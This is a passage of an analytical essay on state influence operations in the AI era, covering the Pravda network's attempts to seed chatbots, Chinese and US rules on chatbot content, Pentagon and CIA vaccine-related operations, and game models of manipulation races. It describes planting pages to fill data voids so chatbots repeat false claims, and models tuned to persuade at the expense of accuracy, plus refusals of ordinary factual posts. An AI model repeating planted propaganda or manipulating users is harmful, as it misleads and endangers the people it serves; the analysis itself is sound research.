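In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested whether the network was influencing chatbots' answers. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread since 2022. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33 per cent of their answers, and news outlets around the world reported the figure.

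A few months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) came to a very different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids*. They put 13 questions based on the network's claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported the false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Only four did both. In most of the other answers that cited a Pravda site, the chatbot warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation campaign, though in about a third of them it treated the site as one source among "conflicting reports".

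All 34 citations came in response to very specific questions, for example about details of supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia that only Pravda sites had reported. Questions about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for information on such a subject uses whatever it finds.

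The two figures differ partly because the tests counted different things. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full list of questions, chose obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and counted some answers even though they had flagged the claim as disinformation. Their own test was small, used only English and took place on a single day. Their figure is probably still the better guide to what an ordinary user would have seen in 2025, since few people ask about invented laboratories in such detail.

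But data voids don't rule out manipulation. A propagandist who understood chatbots would choose subjects nobody else had written about, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that somebody could create a void on purpose. An article in Lawfare attributes some errors to false stories that have spread widely enough to turn up in search results, and others to people who wanted chatbots to repeat them. If voids are the main problem, more journalism on neglected subjects would help, as would a warning from the search engine when reliable pages are scarce. If grooming is the main problem, developers need to find and block the networks, which can register new websites cheaply.

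We also can't learn much about training data from either test, because these chatbots could look up the Pravda sites while answering. If Waight and colleagues are right about where institutions have most influence, English is a bad choice for a propagandist, since so much other English text competes with the propaganda. The same 3.6 million articles might have much more influence in a language with little text online. A state with a very capable AI could also use it to ask chatbots thousands of questions, note where their sources were thin, and write credible pages to fill each gap. But stronger chatbots would also be better at spotting planted pages, so it isn't clear which side would gain.

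### China's content rules

Governments can also tell developers directly what their models may say. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Their stated aims are to promote the healthy development of generative AI and to protect national security, the public interest and people's legal rights. Some provisions, such as those on discrimination and personal data, resemble European rules. But services must also "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and must not generate content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. If the company discovers illegal content, it must stop the service from generating it, retrain the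 model and report to the authorities.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets out how companies can meet these duties. A developer must check samples from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 90 per cent of the model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed kinds of risk. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others. This last rule seems meant to stop companies from refusing anything political as a precaution. Under the standard, answers should also fit "mainstream perception". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei's cloud business and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security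 helped to draft it.

Critics worry that this amounts to censorship. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, noted that the standard's 2024 predecessor included guidance on how to answer questions about China's political system and history. The data rule may matter more in the long run than the rule on answers, because it removes critical text before the model can learn from it. A model trained this way may be unable to tell users what its answers omit. But CSET doubts that Beijing can enforce the stricter provisions, because Chinese companies are competing and releasing new models so quickly.

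The rules cover only services in mainland China, but they may also affect users elsewhere, because a company is unlikely to train a separate model for foreigners if it can avoid the cost. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in *Fortune*, describes a year of warnings from regulators and researchers that models such as DeepSeek spread Beijing's censorship abroad. The favourable English answers from DeepSeek V4 Pro are consistent with this. Chinese companies also release many models for anyone to download, and developers in other countries build products on them, sometimes without telling users which model they are using.

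### American purchasing rules

The United States has no law dictating what chatbots say to the public, but it has tried to influence developers through government purchasing. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned it into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), also known as M-26-04. The stated aim is for the government to get reliable answers free of "harmful ideological biases or social agendas".

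A US budget office memo requires language models that agencies buy to follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Vendors must supply basic documents about the model and a way for users to report violations. Agencies that want more can ask about system prompts, content filters, training outside the United States, and changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules. Contracts must let the agency terminate if a vendor refuses to fix a violation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

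The question about foreign governments' rules would help expose the influence that critics fear from China. A requirement to disclose system prompts could have revealed an instruction like the one that changed Grok. But the memo covers only the government's own purchases, and the answers go to an agency rather than the public.

Agencies have since applied the memo differently. On 28 September 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued a contract clause that drops the two principles. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the June draft had required a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" free of ideological dogmas. Under the final version, vendors need only make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity.

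Three weeks later, on 20 October, the Pentagon took the opposite approach and issued guidance with three templates for buyers: a form for choosing which disclosures to demand, wording for requests to vendors, and wording for contracts. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that its model seems to have broken the principles, and the department can treat a failure to correct the problem as a breach of contract. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the guidance went to the armed services and US Special Operations Command, among others.

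Special Operations Command also wants AI agents for influence operations. The two aims conflict less than they seem to. The neutrality principle restrains developers from building in a slant that the user didn't ask for, so it doesn't cover propaganda that a soldier requests. The budget office also exempts national security systems from the memo, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable.

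Critics doubt that anyone can define neutrality well enough to enforce it. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made this objection to an earlier Pentagon plan that required "model objectivity". In the institute's *Tech leader*, he agrees that the military needs accurate answers but asks what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports a concern that officials could apply the Pentagon's broad wording unevenly and deter smaller firms.

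If an administration can cancel a contract because it judges a model's answers ideological, a developer has a reason to avoid answers the administration dislikes, and it may well change the model that everyone uses rather than keep a separate one for the government. The risk is much smaller than in China, where the state decides what any public chatbot may say and no independent court can overrule it. American vendors can refuse government business, sue, or wait for an election, though some may still prefer to adjust their models quietly.

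### What the companies decide

Governments, publishers and propagandists all have to work through the companies that build the models. In the persuasion experiments, researchers told a model which side to argue. Developers decide whether the public can get such help, and for which causes. A company could let its chatbot argue for joining an alliance but not for leaving it, and could sincerely consider this a safety measure.

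Refusals steer people too, even when they are meant to prevent propaganda. In the tests by Quelle and colleagues, the cautious Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 both often declined to write posts about facts that embarrass Beijing. The reasons were probably very different, but when either model refused, the user got no help.

Leading AI companies have safety frameworks that commit them to test for dangerous abilities before they release a model, but they disagree about whether to include persuasion. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally tracked it alongside abilities such as hacking and weapons design. In April 2025 the company removed it from the list and said it would deal with the risk in other ways, such as investigating influence operations and banning the use of its products for political campaigning. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its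 Frontier Safety Framework, to cover models that somebody could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

OpenAI's approach has some merit, because the harm a persuasive model does depends heavily on how many people it reaches and who is using it, and a test before release measures neither. A threshold is also hard to set when ordinary commercial models already persuade better than professional canvassers. But rules on use protect people only if the company notices the misuse, and they do nothing once someone has downloaded an open model. A framework that tracked persuasion would at least require a company to find out before release if its system could change almost anyone's mind.

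Both frameworks mainly cover what customers might do, and offer much less protection against a company that slants its own chatbot, whether out of conviction, for money or to please a government. Governments have several ways to apply pressure besides purchasing rules. For example, the Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company is challenging in court. Nothing published connects that dispute with the new contract templates.

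Outsiders can detect some slants by asking the same question in two languages or of several models, as Waight and colleagues did. This works as long as the models differ. If most people relied on one superintelligent assistant, or if every major developer gave in to the same pressure, researchers could check the answers only against their own knowledge, and on many subjects they would know less than the AI.

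## Why states accept harm to bystanders and to their own citizens

A government that plants text for a rival's chatbots to learn from may also change what chatbots tell its own citizens, and a false rumour about a medicine can hurt people who have nothing to do with the rivalry. Officials have sometimes gone ahead despite clear warnings of such harm. One reason is that the agency running an operation gets most of the benefit and suffers little of the damage.

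### How an agency decides

Suppose an agency weighs only what it will gain or lose itself. It then acts whenever

*G* > *pL* + *sH*

*G* is the gain the agency expects, *p* is the chance that somebody exposes the operation, and *L* is what the agency would then lose in money, careers and reputation. *H* is the total harm the operation does, and *s* is the share of that harm that falls on the agency.

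In this example with invented numbers, the agency expects a gain of 8. It estimates a 10 per cent chance of exposure, which would mean a loss of 30, and it bears 2 per cent of a total harm of 100. Its expected loss is 3 + 2 = 5, so it goes ahead, although the total harm is more than 12 times its gain. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Agency's expected cost | Does it act for a gain of 8? |
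|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 2 = 5 | Yes |
| Total harm doubles to 200 | 3 + 4 = 7 | Yes |
| Chance of exposure rises to 25 per cent | 7.5 + 2 = 9.5 | No |
| Agency bears 10 per cent of the harm | 3 + 10 = 13 | No |
| Chance of exposure falls to 2 per cent | 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 | Yes |

The total harm would have to exceed 250 to stop this agency, but a chance of exposure just above 20 per cent would be enough.

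An agency can accept harm to its own state's citizens in the same way. If 20 of the 100 units of harm fell on them, a government that counted those units in full would weigh the harm at 23 and refuse. The agency would still weigh it at 5. Someone above the agency has to make it count the harm to citizens in full, and voters can demand this only if they find out about the harm.

The model treats officials as indifferent to everyone outside their agency, which is unfair to many of them. It also uses the gain officials expect, which can be much larger than the actual gain because operators exaggerate their successes.

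### The campaign against Chinese vaccines

Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) revealed that in spring 2020 the US military began a secret campaign to make Filipinos distrust medical aid from China. Soldiers and contractors at an air force base in Tampa, Florida, posed as Filipinos online and disparaged Chinese masks, test kits and the vaccine made by the Chinese company Sinovac. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions. Almost all were created in the summer of 2020 and used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". Together the campaign's accounts had tens of thousands of followers.

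The officers wanted to stop China from gaining influence through its aid. Chinese officials had suggested, without evidence, that an American service member brought the virus to Wuhan. In July 2020 President Duterte said he had asked Xi Jinping for early access to a vaccine, and promised in the same speech not to challenge China in the South China Sea. Joel Schectman, one of the Reuters reporters, told Democracy Now! that people in the Pentagon feared losing the Philippines. The United States was vaccinating Americans first and had little to offer instead, so, as an officer involved put it, "what was left to us was to throw shade on China's" vaccines.

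At least six senior State Department officials objected, arguing that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear. One later said the United States was stooping lower than the Chinese, and another thought relations with Manila were too fragile for the risk. Earlier, their objections might have stopped the campaign, because the military needed the embassy's approval in peacetime. But in 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper had signed a secret order that gave competition with China and Russia the same priority as active combat, so commanders could bypass the diplomats. Politico's *Pentagon weighs keeping Trump-era change to 'psychological operations'* (2021) dates a similar change to the last months of the Trump administration, so Esper may have loosened the rules twice.

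Diplomats would have to repair relations if the campaign came to light. While they had a veto, the military had to take that burden into account, which means a larger *s* in the model. Esper's order made *s* smaller again. The planners seem to have ignored the harm to Filipinos. A senior officer told Reuters, "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective."

US Central Command, which covers the Middle East and Central Asia, ran its own version, using more than 150 fake accounts to tell Muslims that the Chinese vaccine contained pork gelatin and might be forbidden to them. Sinovac said its vaccine contained nothing from pigs, and many Islamic authorities allowed vaccines with pork gelatin anyway because they saved lives.

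Facebook warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that Facebook staff had easily spotted the accounts. The military promised to stop its Covid messages but carried on. Facebook then went to the new Biden administration, whose National Security Council ordered an end to the anti-vaccine posts in spring 2021. Some deceptive messages about Covid continued into that summer.

No one knows how much harm the campaign did. Sinovac's vaccine was the main one used in the Philippines from March 2021 until early 2022. By June 2021 only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated, and Duterte threatened to jail people who refused vaccination. But the vaccine had been available for only three months, and a scare over a dengue vaccine had already made Filipinos wary. Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died because of them. This uncertainty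 protects the Pentagon even though the campaign has been exposed, because nobody can show that it caused any particular death.

The consequences were mild. The Philippine Senate held a hearing at which Senator Imee Marcos called the campaign "evil, wicked, dangerous, unethical". According to Reuters' *U.S. told Philippines it made 'missteps' in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024), the Pentagon privately admitted to Manila that it had questioned the vaccine's safety and made "some missteps". In public, a spokesman said an initial review had found the military not responsible for the troubling posts Reuters cited, but he would not say whether contractors had written them.

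An internal audit criticised the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from. In February 2024 the company won a $493 million contract to keep providing clandestine influence services. Better concealment would lower *p* but not *H*, so an agency that learned only to hide its accounts better would be more willing to run another campaign.

### The fall in vaccination in Pakistan

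The best measurement of harm to bystanders comes from an espionage operation that was not meant to change anyone's opinions. In 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, so it recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive as cover for collecting DNA from children there. The health workers he hired did not know this. *The Guardian* revealed the ruse in July, two months after American forces killed bin Laden. The Pakistani Taliban then told parents that vaccinators were spies and that polio drives were a plot to sterilise Muslims.

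Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, compared children born before and after the news, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. Vaccination rates had followed similar trends in both kinds of district before the news. Afterwards, they fell by 23 to 39 per cent more in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support than in those at the 10th. Each standard deviation of extra support was also associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district, which nearly doubled the average.

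Girls' vaccination rates fell by about three percentage points more than boys', which fits a rumour that the vaccine would sterilise girls in particular. Vaccination drives were no less frequent in the strongly Islamist districts, so rates probably fell because fewer parents wanted the vaccines. Parents also became less likely to take sick children to trained doctors.

These figures compare districts, so they don't show how large the fall was across Pakistan as a whole. They also can't fully separate the effect of the news from the effect of the Taliban's use of it. The effect was concentrated where many people did not follow or trust mainstream media, so the Taliban's propaganda probably mattered a great deal.

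Any harm in the Philippines came from posts that people believed while the campaign was secret, whereas the harm in Pakistan came after journalists exposed the operation. Exposure may restrain an agency next time, but it can also harm bystanders. This is a better argument against using vaccinators as cover than for keeping operations secret, though an agency could use it to defend secrecy.

### Harms that AI adds

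At least four kinds of harm from AI influence operations are plausible, though nobody has measured them as carefully as Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann measured the fall in vaccination.

False claims can spread back to the country that made them, and *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America* (Biddle, 2026) notes that the porous internet makes this hard to prevent. The article reports that the Pentagon already uses AI propaganda on La Tilde, a site that mixes personal finance guides with articles praising American military efforts in Latin America. Americans can read it too, since tens of millions of them speak Spanish and anyone else can translate a page instantly. A government can also fool itself, for example if its analysts mistake its own fake accounts for real foreign opinion.

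Propaganda can also pollute the text that chatbots learn from. Even if X deletes an account, it can't delete the copies of the account's posts that AI developers have already collected. The pork claims targeted people in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan. Their national languages have far less text online than English, so there is less to dilute such claims. An operator could use AI to publish thousands of articles making such a claim, and a chatbot might repeat it to a worried parent years after the operation ended.

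Someone who talks at length to a system tuned to influence them faces a more direct risk. Training a model to persuade can make it less accurate, and rewarding it for turning people against a Chinese vaccine gives it no incentive to mention that the person it is talking to is 80 and has a weak heart. A companion bot could also exploit loneliness, because lonely people come back more often. No state is known to have done this to foreigners, but the person harmed would struggle to recognise it, let alone prove it.

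People may also stop trusting accurate sources. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, the research firm Cyabra counted more than 145 million views of Iran-linked disinformation in under two weeks, according to The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine*. Some of the fakes imitated the technical tools people use to check whether an image is real. Task & Purpose's *Military families face waves of AI videos meant to sow discord* reports that debunkings came hours or days after the false claims, and that relatives of American soldiers didn't know where to find accurate information. Central Command published a "fact check" video, but its own fake accounts had earlier warned Muslims about pork in vaccines, so anyone who remembered that had a reason to doubt the video.

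Governments also suffer from this loss of trust. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, warned in August 2026 that AI fakes could make any data doubtful and said people had tried AI hoaxes on his headquarters, according to InternetUA's *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити* (2026), a Ukrainian account. The same command wants AI agents for influence operations.

### The reasons officials give

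Many officials say they have to act quickly. Special Operations Command thinks online debate moves too fast for its staff. General Bryan Fenton, who then led the command, told lawmakers in 2025 that the American security apparatus deserved an "F" for its information operations, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Commanders had also complained that waiting for embassies slowed their replies to Beijing.

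In the Philippines, the military bypassed the diplomats because they disagreed, not because they were slow. They gave their objections in video calls, and there was plenty of time, since the campaign began almost a year before Sinovac's vaccine arrived. Speed matters more when a false report of captured soldiers is spreading during a war. But the families who read such a report want an answer from a source they can identify, and fake accounts can't give them one.

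Officials also point to a rival that behaves worse. The US Justice Department says Chinese intelligence operatives used networks of fake accounts to blame an American army laboratory for Covid. Shawn Chenoweth, the White House's first director of cognitive advantage, argues in The Cipher Brief's *The Country’s First ‘Cognitive Advantage’ Chief* that a government can only take part in the contest for information or stay out of it. If he is right, staying out leaves the audience to China, and avoiding that loss increases *G*.

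But a government can also take part openly. Nakashima reports in *Pentagon opens sweeping review of clandestine psychological operations*, a 2022 *Washington Post* article, that Central Command used invented people in 2020 to spread true information from American health authorities about the virus's origins. The health authorities could have published it under their own name. Nakashima also describes a study by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory of accounts that Facebook and Twitter had removed. Most of the accounts' posts received no more than a handful of likes or retweets, and the two accounts with the most followers declared their link to the US military.

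Follower counts don't measure persuasion, and some aims, such as getting into a terrorist group's private chat, require a false identity. But the evidence suggests that the fake accounts gained little in reaching a large public. A rival's behaviour also does not reduce the harm to third parties. Filipinos would have borne the risk of going unvaccinated whatever China had said about the laboratory.

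A third defence is that any harm is small and temporary. The Pentagon implied this when it referred to "some missteps". Chenoweth thinks a government can gain an advantage and lose it within hours, because people keep hearing new things and changing their minds. Opinions do tend to drift back, and in the British experiments of 2025 more than half of the AI's persuasive effect had faded after a month.

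But people can't always undo what they did while they held an opinion. Someone who skips a vaccine may catch the disease before changing their mind. In Pakistan, children born around the time of the news remained less vaccinated. The effect was weaker for those born after mid-2012, possibly because vaccination workers had begun to enlist religious leaders. Recovery took more than a year and may have needed that deliberate effort, and a child paralysed by polio doesn't recover when vaccination rates do. Chenoweth himself says that "there is no control" in the information space, and officials can't promise that a message will have small effects if they can't control where it goes.

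### What has restrained agencies

Researchers have done more than anyone else to make the Pentagon change its rules. Complaints from Facebook had led to an internal review, and a draft called for tighter policies, training and oversight. Two officials told Nakashima that the Pentagon's leaders did little with the draft until August 2022, when Graphika and Stanford published their study of more than 150 fake personas and media sites. The next month Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief, ordered the commands to explain what operations they had run, whom they had targeted, how, and whether the operations had worked. AFP's *Is the Pentagon using Twitter for disinformation?* (2022) reports that a spokesman confirmed the review but neither confirmed nor denied that the military had run the accounts.

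The Pentagon then withdrew parts of Esper's order. Commanders must again work closely with American diplomats in the country they want to influence, and the new policy restricts messages aimed at whole populations. In December 2022 Congress passed a law that requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 48 hours of carrying out a new plan for psychological operations. The notice must describe the audience, methods, cost and desired outcome. The law also bars the military from spending money on clandestine operations designed to influence American opinion.

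These rules make an agency answer for more of the harm it does, but Congress learns of a plan only after it starts, and the committees represent nobody in the target country. The duty to notify covers only new plans and changes in a plan's scope, so AI agents could write and test thousands of messages under a single plan without triggering another notice.

Secret influence work also continues. Techdirt's *Cool Cool Cool* (2026) describes a hidden Pentagon network of influencers on X. Special Operations Command promises that its AI tools will follow the Pentagon's rules on responsible AI, but the office in charge of those rules had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026).

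AI makes influence campaigns harder to expose in some ways, since generated messages don't have to share a slogan as the Philippine accounts did. But X traced the Central Command accounts through internet addresses and browser data, which better writing does not hide. Investigators also have AI, although according to InternetUA, former State Department officials told Defense One that Washington has weakened units at the FBI and the aid agency USAID that monitored foreign influence.

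AI also makes it cheap to run many operations at once, which can lower the expected reputational loss from each one. Suppose an agency runs ten operations like the one in the example, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of exposure, and can suffer the reputational loss of 30 only once. The chance that at least one is exposed is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so the expected loss is about 19.5, or roughly 2 per operation instead of 3. An agency that journalists have already exposed has even less to lose.

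Outside professionals have won a narrower promise from the CIA. In January 2013 the deans of twelve American schools of public health protested to President Obama about the vaccine ruse. That August the CIA's director, John Brennan, ruled out using vaccination programmes or their workers in operations. The White House announced the policy only in May 2014, after polio had spread further in Pakistan, and neither it nor the CIA admitted an error, according to iNFOnews' *After polio outbreaks, CIA promises never again to use vaccination programs*. The CIA (2014) said it was publicising the policy to rebut a claim militants used to justify attacks on vaccinators. The pledge did not cover the Pentagon or propaganda about vaccines, and in 2020 the military started its campaign in the Philippines. AI hardly affects this kind of pressure, which depends on respected people knowing what happened and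 objecting in public.

Courts have done little to restrain agencies. Marcos asked whether the Philippines had any legal recourse, but states are generally immune from lawsuits in one another's courts over what their armed forces do, and a family would also have to prove that a post caused a death. Pakistan sentenced Afridi to 33 years in prison but did not punish the Americans who recruited him. AI might make proof easier in one respect, because a chatbot's logs would record exactly what it told each person, but the agency would hold the logs and could classify or delete them.

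Staff can refuse to take part, or they can reveal what they know. No one in Tampa is known to have refused, and the State Department officials who objected lost the argument. The vaccinators hired in Abbottabad couldn't object to the operation's purpose because nobody had told them what it was. Leaks worked better, but they came late. Reuters uncovered the Philippine campaign by interviewing more than two dozen people, including current and former officials and contractors. The Pentagon has since banned reporters from soliciting information from its staff without authorisation, a rule that the press freedom group CPJ has urged it to reconsider.

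AI weakens this restraint most. A campaign that took a large staff of soldiers and contractors in 2020 might need only a handful of people, which leaves few to object or talk to a reporter. A model may refuse in their place, but it does not usually report the request to anyone.

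## Whether AI manipulation makes rivalry between states less stable

A government might run influence operations even if it took into account all the harm they did to its own citizens, because stopping would not make a rival stop. Two governments can therefore go on manipulating each other's publics although both would be better off if neither did. AI makes this more likely if it raises what a state can gain from manipulation or lowers the cost, and it has already made propaganda cheaper to produce.

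### Why rivals turn to influence

Nuclear weapons have made it very dangerous for one great power to attack another. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that nuclear weapons keep North Korea fairly safe from invasion, even though it has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the United States' population. He compares conflicts between major powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which depended on size, strength and skill, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the issue can win even if its army is weaker.

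Influence operations suit this kind of contest because they can reduce how much a rival is willing to risk, for example by convincing its voters that a distant island isn't worth a war. Democracies are particularly exposed because their voters dislike casualties and can remove leaders who accept them. According to ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals, Iran uses information operations to make up for its weaker conventional forces, hoping to break Western resolve and negotiate on better terms. It times some of them to coincide with missile launches so that its version of events spreads before anyone can check it. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, at the US National Defense University, warns that AI-enabled operations can also divide an alliance and so delay its response in a crisis.

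A state can also deny an influence operation more easily than a missile strike. Nobody has proved that Tehran was behind the invented journalists whom OpenAI exposed. Denial doesn't always work. In March 2026 the US Justice Department seized four internet domains that Iran's intelligence ministry had used to publish stolen personal data and threaten dissidents, but losing four domains does a state little harm.

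### A two-state game

Suppose two states each decide whether to manipulate the other's public. A state that does so gains *b* and loses *c*, which includes the expected loss from exposure. A state whose public is manipulated suffers harm *h*. The table shows one state's result in each case, first as a formula and then for *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *h* = 4. The rival faces the same choices.

| | Rival holds back | Rival manipulates |
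|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0 | −*h* = −4 |
| State manipulates | *b* − *c* = 2 | *b* − *c* − *h* = −2 |

A state's payoff is *b* − *c* = 2 higher if it manipulates, whatever its rival does. Both states therefore manipulate whenever *c* is less than *b*, and each ends up with −2 instead of the 0 it would get if both held back. Both prefer mutual restraint whenever *b* is less than *c* + *h*, which is true here because 3 is less than 5.

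If *c* rises to 4 and nothing else changes, a state that manipulates alone gets −1. A state whose rival is already manipulating gets −5 if it joins in and −4 if it doesn't. Neither state then has a reason to manipulate, and the race ends.

The harm, *h*, is the same in both cases because it does not affect either state's choice. Greater harm makes the race worse for both states but does not stop it. Teaching citizens to recognise manipulation will therefore help end the race only if it also reduces what the rival gains.

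These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *b* or *c* for a real state. The evidence suggests *b* has been small so far, since no one has shown that an AI-assisted state campaign measurably shifted public opinion, and most of the effect of a conversation with AI fades within months. The cost *c* has probably fallen, because AI writes and translates cheaply and the Pentagon suffered little when reporters exposed its campaign against Chinese vaccines. But if the true *b* were 0.5 and operators' inflated reports led officials to believe it was 3, both states would keep running operations that weren't worth their cost.

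A superintelligence could make *b* much larger. Its effect on *c* is harder to guess, because it could help one state hide its operations and help the other find them.

A more elaborate model suggests that attitudes as well as costs can drive such a race. *Noncooperative dynamics in election interference* (Dewhurst, Danforth and Dodds, 2019) models a country, Red, that wants one candidate to win Blue's election, while Blue wants to limit Red's influence. The polls drift at random, and each country's efforts push them one way or the other. Costs rise with the square of effort, so doubling the effort costs four times as much.

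In the model, each side's best effort at any moment is proportional to how much a small push in the polls would improve its expected result. A side that cares only about winning or losing gains a great deal from a small push when the election is close and the vote is near. Dewhurst and colleagues found that if just one country has this all-or-nothing attitude, both spend more and more. Blue can start this escalation as easily as a country bent on electing its favourite, if it tolerates foreign influence up to some limit and treats anything beyond it as a total defeat. The model reproduces many features of the timing of Russian troll activity in 2016, but it doesn't show that the trolls moved the polls.

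### Whether an early lead feeds itself

In the simple game the two states are equal, but many writers expect one to get ahead. Its lead could then grow, because each generation of AI can help to design the next. This is alarming if Amodei is right that only comparable AI can defend people against AI propaganda. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, likewise expects that a country without such AI could not stop a hostile country that had it.

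Small Wars Journal (2026) makes a similar claim for a different reason. It argues that an alliance that gathers training data and builds systems to detect and answer influence campaigns before the next conflict will start with an advantage that rivals cannot quickly overcome by buying systems later. This seems plausible for detection, which depends on years of records of how hostile accounts behave. It is less convincing for persuasion, because opinions drift back after people are persuaded and data about last year's grievances goes out of date.

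Vaynman and Volpe, in another chapter of the RAND collection, expected the major powers to reach each milestone in AI at nearly the same time. They thought a country with a temporary lead would be too unsure how large the lead was to risk anything dramatic. They wrote in 2025, before METR estimated that AI was roughly doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, so a runaway lead now looks more likely than it did then.

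A state that leads in AI does not necessarily have an equal lead in persuasion. With training, a small open model matched the persuasiveness of a much larger one, and reaching an audience is harder than convincing it. A state that trails in AI might therefore stay close in persuasive skill while falling far behind in hacking, planning or running hundreds of front organisations.

Fearon thinks even a large lead in AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another, because a disarming strike would need thousands of untested steps to go right. He calls it "fanciful" that an AI could make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wanted, and expects more division and distrust instead. But he also considers whether AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons, and isn't sure what anyone could do about it. His confidence in the nuclear balance therefore depends partly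 on the sceptics being right that AI's power to persuade is limited.

Leaders might act on the fear of an AI that could manipulate their country's politics before anyone knew whether it was possible. Mueller lists tools that could "manipulate and reprogram adversary political systems" among the powers that enthusiasts ascribe to advanced AI. A government that believed its rival would soon have such tools might attack the rival's laboratories or data centres first. Mueller thinks wars between great powers will remain the easiest to deter, since they would be so obviously destructive, and worries more about smaller or covert attacks that escalate. He advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what its AI will do. AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate, because bold claims attract investors.

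### Autocracies' advantages and fears

An autocracy that controls its media suffers less from foreign manipulation. Suppose *h* is 1 for the autocracy and 4 for the democracy, while *b* is 3 and *c* is 1 for both. When both manipulate, the autocracy gets 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and the democracy gets 3 − 1 − 4 = −2. The autocracy now prefers mutual manipulation to mutual restraint, so it would refuse a treaty unless the democracy offered it something else in return.

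Censorship also reduces the democracy's gain from manipulation. If that gain fell from 3 to 0.5, the democracy would stop manipulating because the effort would no longer be worthwhile, and the autocracy would carry on alone. This fits Western officers' complaint that closed countries can reach open ones much more easily than the reverse.

But a government that depends on censorship may have more to lose once information gets through. Democracies are used to hostile opinions, and their governments can lose an election without the system collapsing. If AI could get past the censors, as Amodei hopes, *h* might be larger for the autocracy, giving it a reason to negotiate. Beijing's detailed rules on what chatbots may say suggest that it takes this danger seriously.

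An autocrat may also distrust his own tools, because an AI that can persuade foreigners might also turn his officials against him. A model trained without criticism of the government may also answer foreign critics badly. The evidence that these problems hamper operations abroad is weak. DeepSeek's V4 Flash avoided most facts that embarrassed Beijing but still wrote posts for most of the state propaganda claims that researchers gave it. China's rules for generative AI apply only to services for the public, so its army can train a model without those limits.

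### Rival spheres

The contest could also settle into a stalemate. Amodei fears that several powers with equally strong AI might divide the world into autocratic spheres, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. None could defeat the others, but each could repress its own people. Their relations might be quite stable, so stability between states is a poor measure of whether things have gone well.

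Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons supports the idea that the powers could not conquer one another. His doubts about mass persuasion weaken the idea that each could control its own people, but a ruler doesn't need everyone to agree with him if he can find and silence those who don't. Surveillance might do more than propaganda to keep such a sphere together.

China's content rules and the slant in chatbots' answers in the languages of countries without a free press are early signs of separation. But the separation is incomplete, because developers worldwide download Chinese models.

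Most countries don't build leading AI models, so their citizens will use foreign assistants. Rival powers would then compete to supply these assistants, much as they now compete for newspaper space in Latin America. Amodei also worries about autocracies that buy surveillance technology from China, and about undemocratic countries whose governments could seize large data centres on their territory and run AI on them.

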